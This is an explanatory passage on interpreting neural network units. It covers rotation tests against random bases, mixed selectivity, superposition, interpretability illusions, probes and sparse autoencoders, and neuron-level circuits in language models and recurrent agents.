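A layer can carry a variable perfectly even though no single unit follows it closely. Suppose an agent tracks two unrelated variables, x and y, each +1 half of the time and −1 otherwise, in a layer of two units. In one network, the first unit equals x and the other equals y. In another network, the same information sits at an angle of 45 degrees to the units:

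v₁ = (x + y)/√2  and  v₂ = (y − x)/√2

| x | y | Units on the axes | Units after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1, +1 | +1.41, 0 |
| +1 | −1 | +1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| −1 | +1 | −1, +1 | 0, +1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

The correlation between each rotated unit and each variable has an absolute value of 0.71. An analyst who looked only at the strongest activations of v₁ would conclude that it detects the combination "x and y are both +1". A later layer can still recover both variables exactly, by computing x as (v₁ − v₂)/√2 and y as (v₁ + v₂)/√2.

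A variable can be harder to find in a wider layer. If it is an equal mixture of 256 independent units, it correlates with each of them at only about 0.06. A search for single units would find nothing notable, although a linear probe could recover the variable exactly.

### Why some units have a special status

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when the choice of axes matters. If one layer's output goes straight into the next layer's weights, an engineer could multiply the output by a matrix M and the next weights by its inverse. The network would behave identically, but every unit would be different. Nothing in such a network favours the original units over other directions, so it has no "privileged basis". The paper gives word embeddings and the transformer's residual stream as examples.

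A function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom to rotate variables across units. Suppose x = +1, y = −1, and the layer sets negative values to zero. If each variable has its own unit, (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which preserves x. The rotated version, (0, −1.41), becomes (0, 0), and no later layer can recover x. MLP neurons and convolutional channels pass through functions of this kind, which creates pressure during training to align useful variables with units.

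The gates of an LSTM have a similar effect. If x and y occupy separate entries of the memory c, forget gates of 0 and 1 erase x and keep y. In the rotated network, erasing x means changing both entries to y/√2, and no fixed pair of gate values does that. Storing two variables in different units therefore helps an agent that must forget one and keep the other, though the agent may not store them that way.

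*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested how much the units matter in image classifiers. The researchers randomly rotated an early layer's output, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the early layers had never been trained.

Despite that result, another training run might not produce the same units. In the same study, two trained networks matched each other unit by unit less well than two untrained ones, except at the narrowest widths. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that classifiers trained from different seeds matched better in their original units than after a random rotation. These findings are compatible because they use different baselines, untrained networks in the first case and rotated copies of the trained networks in the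 second.

### Comparing the best unit with random rotations

An analyst can apply the same comparison to a task variable:

1. Rescale every unit to the same variance, so that a few very large units don't dominate the rotated axes.
2. Pick the unit with the highest absolute correlation on half of the episodes, and score it on the other half.
3. Multiply the activations by a random rotation matrix and repeat the search on the rotated axes.
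4. Do this for many rotations and compare the original score with the resulting distribution.

A probe on the whole layer can do equally well after any rotation, so a difference in this test reflects how individual units relate to the variable, not the total information in the layer. If one of 256 independent units tracked the variable perfectly, it would score 1, while the best axis after a random rotation would typically score about 0.19. If the original units score no higher than the rotated axes, they have no special relation to the variable.

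De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran this kind of test on the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each target to the coordinate that correlated best with it on some inputs, then scored the match on others. When the targets were units in another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original coordinates scored higher in all 12 comparisons.

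The original coordinates also did slightly better at matching human brain responses to sentences and linguistic features such as correct grammar or a word's emotional tone. For the features, the average advantage was between 0.02 and 0.05. But the best rotation de Varda and colleagues found beat the original coordinates in every model and on every target. One rotation fitted to 16 feature tasks together did about as well as separate rotations, so the gap did not come from tailoring the axes to each feature.

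Training seems to produce most of the coordinates' small advantage. In pairs of models that differed only in seed and data order, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam training algorithm may contribute to it. They also suggest that a coordinate may inherit the tuning of MLP neurons if it receives most of its input from a few of them.

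So, on average, a residual-stream coordinate is only slightly better than an arbitrary direction. Particular coordinates could be exceptions, but claims about them, such as claims about value neurons, need to be checked with the rotation test.

### Mixed selectivity

A unit may respond to several variables because of rotation or because the task requires the network to combine them. Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" in 2013 for prefrontal neurons that encode combinations of variables, as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* recounts. The mixing can be linear, as in v₁, or nonlinear, where the response to one variable depends on the value of another.

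Nonlinear mixing lets later layers draw more distinctions between conditions. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, the main finding of the 2013 work is that nonlinearly mixed neurons raise the dimensionality of the population's activity, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify it. The number of ways a linear readout can divide up the conditions grows exponentially with dimensionality.

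The two-armed task shows why this matters. To update its belief, the agent needs the product a × r, which shows which arm the last outcome favoured. No weighted sum of a choice unit and a reward unit can produce it. Now add a unit q that is 1 after a win on arm +1 and 0 otherwise. A linear readout can then compute

a × r = 4q − a − r − 1

The mixed unit q is difficult to label with one variable, but it makes the product available.

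Mixed selectivity is common in artificial networks and doesn't require training. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated networks of 1,000 units with fixed random recurrent connections. In 99.9% of the units, the response to the phase of the task depended on the choice. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* studied a recurrent network trained to judge either colour or motion depending on a cue. It reports that about 22% of units responded to both the rule and the stimulus.

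Pure units can exist alongside units with mixed selectivity. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex that tracked only a number or only a decision, as well as neurons that tracked combinations. But if tuning varies continuously from unit to unit, a few units will look nearly pure because they lie at one end of the range. Plotting every unit's regression coefficients, as Shin and colleagues did for action values, shows whether the pure units form a separate group.

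### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues proposed that units may also have mixed responses because the network represents more features than it has units. They call this superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent most of the time, the overlap between their directions rarely causes problems.

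In their small demonstration, a model was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the model represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

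If five features are represented by directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, with value 1, linear readouts give cos 72°, or 0.31, for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The network can remove these errors by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero, though this also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. An absent feature still gets a positive reading when both its neighbours are present and the other two features are absent, which is rare if each feature is present 10% of the time.

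If one of the five directions lies along a unit, that unit also rises by 0.31 for two of the other features and falls by 0.81 for the remaining two. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called "polysemantic". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because a simple rotation also produces them.

| Arrangement | Expected tuning of a unit | Can a rotation give each variable its own axis? |
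|---|---|---|
| One variable per unit | One variable matters | It already has one |
| Rotation, or linear mixing | Several variables matter, and their effects add up | Yes |
| Nonlinear mixing | The effect of one variable depends on another | Only if the layer also carries each variable separately |
| Superposition | Several features matter, most of them rare | No, because there are more features than axes |

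An agent with 48 units and a few task variables does not need superposition. Superposition is much more plausible in a language model, which has to represent a vast number of rare topics and phrases.

### Units that look clean on one dataset

The situations an analyst records also affect whether a unit appears to track a single variable. If y is +1 throughout a recording, the rotated unit v₁ equals (x + 1)/√2 and correlates perfectly with x, but if x is fixed and y varies, the same unit correlates perfectly with y. Both correlations would be statistically significant and would replicate on new episodes of the same kind.

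Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem in BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the final layer. The highest-ranked sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

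To measure how common such patterns were, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them.

| How the researchers chose the sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Furthest along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The neurons did no better than random directions. This fits the rotation argument, because the neurons were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state rather than MLP neurons. The annotated neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

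Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. But for 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs tested, far more than chance would produce, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in all four datasets.

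An agent's policy can make a unit appear to track one variable when it actually responds to another or to both, because a well-trained agent seldom visits states that would distinguish the two. The analyst should therefore repeat the scoring with different levels, reward probabilities and forced actions, and plot the unit's full range of activations instead of only the strongest.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

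The simplest alternative to a single unit is a linear probe, which finds a direction for a variable no matter how the network spreads it across units. But the analyst has to name the variable in advance, and the probe may find information that the agent never uses. If several units carry similar signals, many different weightings work almost equally well, so the probe's weights are weak evidence of each unit's role.

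A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being told what they represent. It turns a vector of activations x into a longer list of features,

f = g(W(x − b) + b′)

where W, b and b′ are learned and g usually sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. In the pentagon example, an SAE with five features could in principle recover all five directions from the two activations.

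*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the network's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept may split into several features, and a general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one has taken over its role. An SAE also has to be trained separately, which makes following a network throughout training resource-intensive.

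### Reversal learning in cortex and recurrent networks

Population trajectories show how a whole layer's activity moves over time along a few chosen directions. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) used them to compare two monkeys with 40 trained recurrent networks. The task resembles the two-armed one. One option is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swap once, at an unannounced trial near the middle of a block.

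Kim and colleagues recorded between 573 and 1,023 prefrontal neurons at once. They regressed each neuron's activity on the choice and on the probability of a reversal, and used the coefficients to define one direction for each variable. Projecting the activity onto these directions gives two numbers at each moment, which can be compared between monkeys and networks without matching individual units to neurons.

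In both, activity along the reversal direction was well described by a running sum:

activity on the next trial = activity on this trial + shift due to the outcome

A missing reward usually raised the activity and a reward lowered it. The activity peaked on the trial when the animal or network switched, then fell whatever the outcome. A belief about which option is better would keep its new value after the switch, so this activity seems closer to the current pressure to switch.

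Within a trial, the monkeys' neural activity was steady at first, then changed rapidly once the options appeared. A model given only the activity at the start of a trial predicted the rest of the activity's path with an average error of 13% of the path's size. The paths for different levels of evidence kept their order, so the population preserved the information about the evidence while its activity changed. An analyst who recorded one neuron at one fixed level of activity could easily miss this.

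To test whether the reversal direction affects behaviour, Kim and colleagues pushed the networks' activity along it before the choice. Pushing the activity up made the networks switch earlier, and pushing it down delayed the switch. Both effects were significantly stronger than those of pushing along a random direction. That control is fairly weak, since a random direction may barely overlap with the activity that normally drives the network. Pushing along the direction of another task variable would be a harder test.

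The similarity between monkeys and networks also comes partly from how the networks were trained. They learned to imitate a Bayesian model of the monkeys' switching, and their activity was steady at the start of a trial only if training also required them to hold their output at zero before choosing. Kim and colleagues did not stimulate the monkeys' neurons, so the evidence for an effect on choice comes only from the networks.

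### Networks with one to four units

Another way to make units readable is to use very few of them. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained small GRUs to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. On the animal tasks, networks with one to four units predicted choices as well as larger networks did, and outperformed more than 30 standard models of learning. The human data came from more complex tasks and needed 5 to 20 units.

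A network with one unit holds all its memory in a single number. Ji-An and colleagues express this number as the log-odds L of choosing one action over the other, and plot how much L changes after each combination of choice and reward. For a Bayesian learner in the reversal task, a loss on one arm has the same effect as a win on the other. In the network fitted to a monkey's choices, losses instead moved L towards zero, where both actions are equally likely, which is typical of model-free learning.

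With two units, the meaning of each comes partly from the design. In one version, each unit feeds only one action's score:

score of action i = βᵢhᵢ

This "diagonal" readout prevents the rotation described at the start of this section, because mixing the two units would change the scores. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action's unit moved towards that of the other unit instead of zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network.

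These networks required 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the standard models, although in one task 350 were enough when a larger network trained on all the subjects served as a teacher. Because the networks model behaviour, their units show what the subject must keep track of, but not which neurons do so.

The same plots can be used on artificial agents. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had found signs of model-based learning in their meta-reinforcement-learning agent on the two-step task. Ji-An and colleagues trained such an agent and found that its log-odds changed more like those of a Bayesian learner. For the two-armed agent, an analyst could fit tiny networks to the logged policy probabilities. If a one-unit network predicts them as well as a ten-unit one, the agent's choices depend on a single number, and the analyst can search the full network for one direction that encodes it.

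### The case for single neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on single neurons too early, partly because they recorded the wrong activations. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, as it chose between singular and plural verbs. For each neuron, they estimated its contribution by multiplying the change in its activation between a singular and a plural version of a sentence by the effect of a small change in that activation on the output. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions as a "circuit" and set the rest to their means:

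faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

The score is the model's preference for the correct verb form. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. Arora and colleagues also ablated only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete.

Circuits built from MLP activations, recorded just after the nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output. The rotation argument predicts this difference, because the output is the same information after another weight matrix has mixed it. With a better estimate of each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on held-out sentences, comparable to circuits of SAE features. The pattern was similar in two Gemma models.

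Arora and colleagues then asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

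This is strong evidence that small sets of neurons can control particular behaviours. Each neuron may still be hard to interpret, because a neuron in a 200-neuron circuit can respond to many unrelated things elsewhere. The researchers also chose the 23 by hand and excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The results are compatible with those of de Varda and colleagues, who studied the residual stream, where no function acts on each coordinate separately.

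### Choosing the level

Three scores on held-out episodes are usually enough to choose a level of analysis: those of the best single unit, the best axis after random rotations, and a linear probe on the whole layer.

| Result | What to analyse | What to change in an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The best unit is far above the rotations and close to the probe | The unit | That unit |
| The best unit is above the rotations but well below the probe | A small group, adding units until their joint score approaches the probe's | The whole group |
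| The best unit is no better than the rotations, but the probe succeeds | A direction | Activity along that direction |

Taufeeque and colleagues' path channels belong in the middle row, since several channels share each direction of movement. If the analyst can't name the variables in advance, an SAE can suggest candidates, which then need the same tests. If the question is how an estimate changes during a trial, a trajectory along the probe's direction is usually more informative than any one unit. The analyst should repeat the comparison under different task conditions, because a unit that matches the probe in one setting may perform much worse than it in another.
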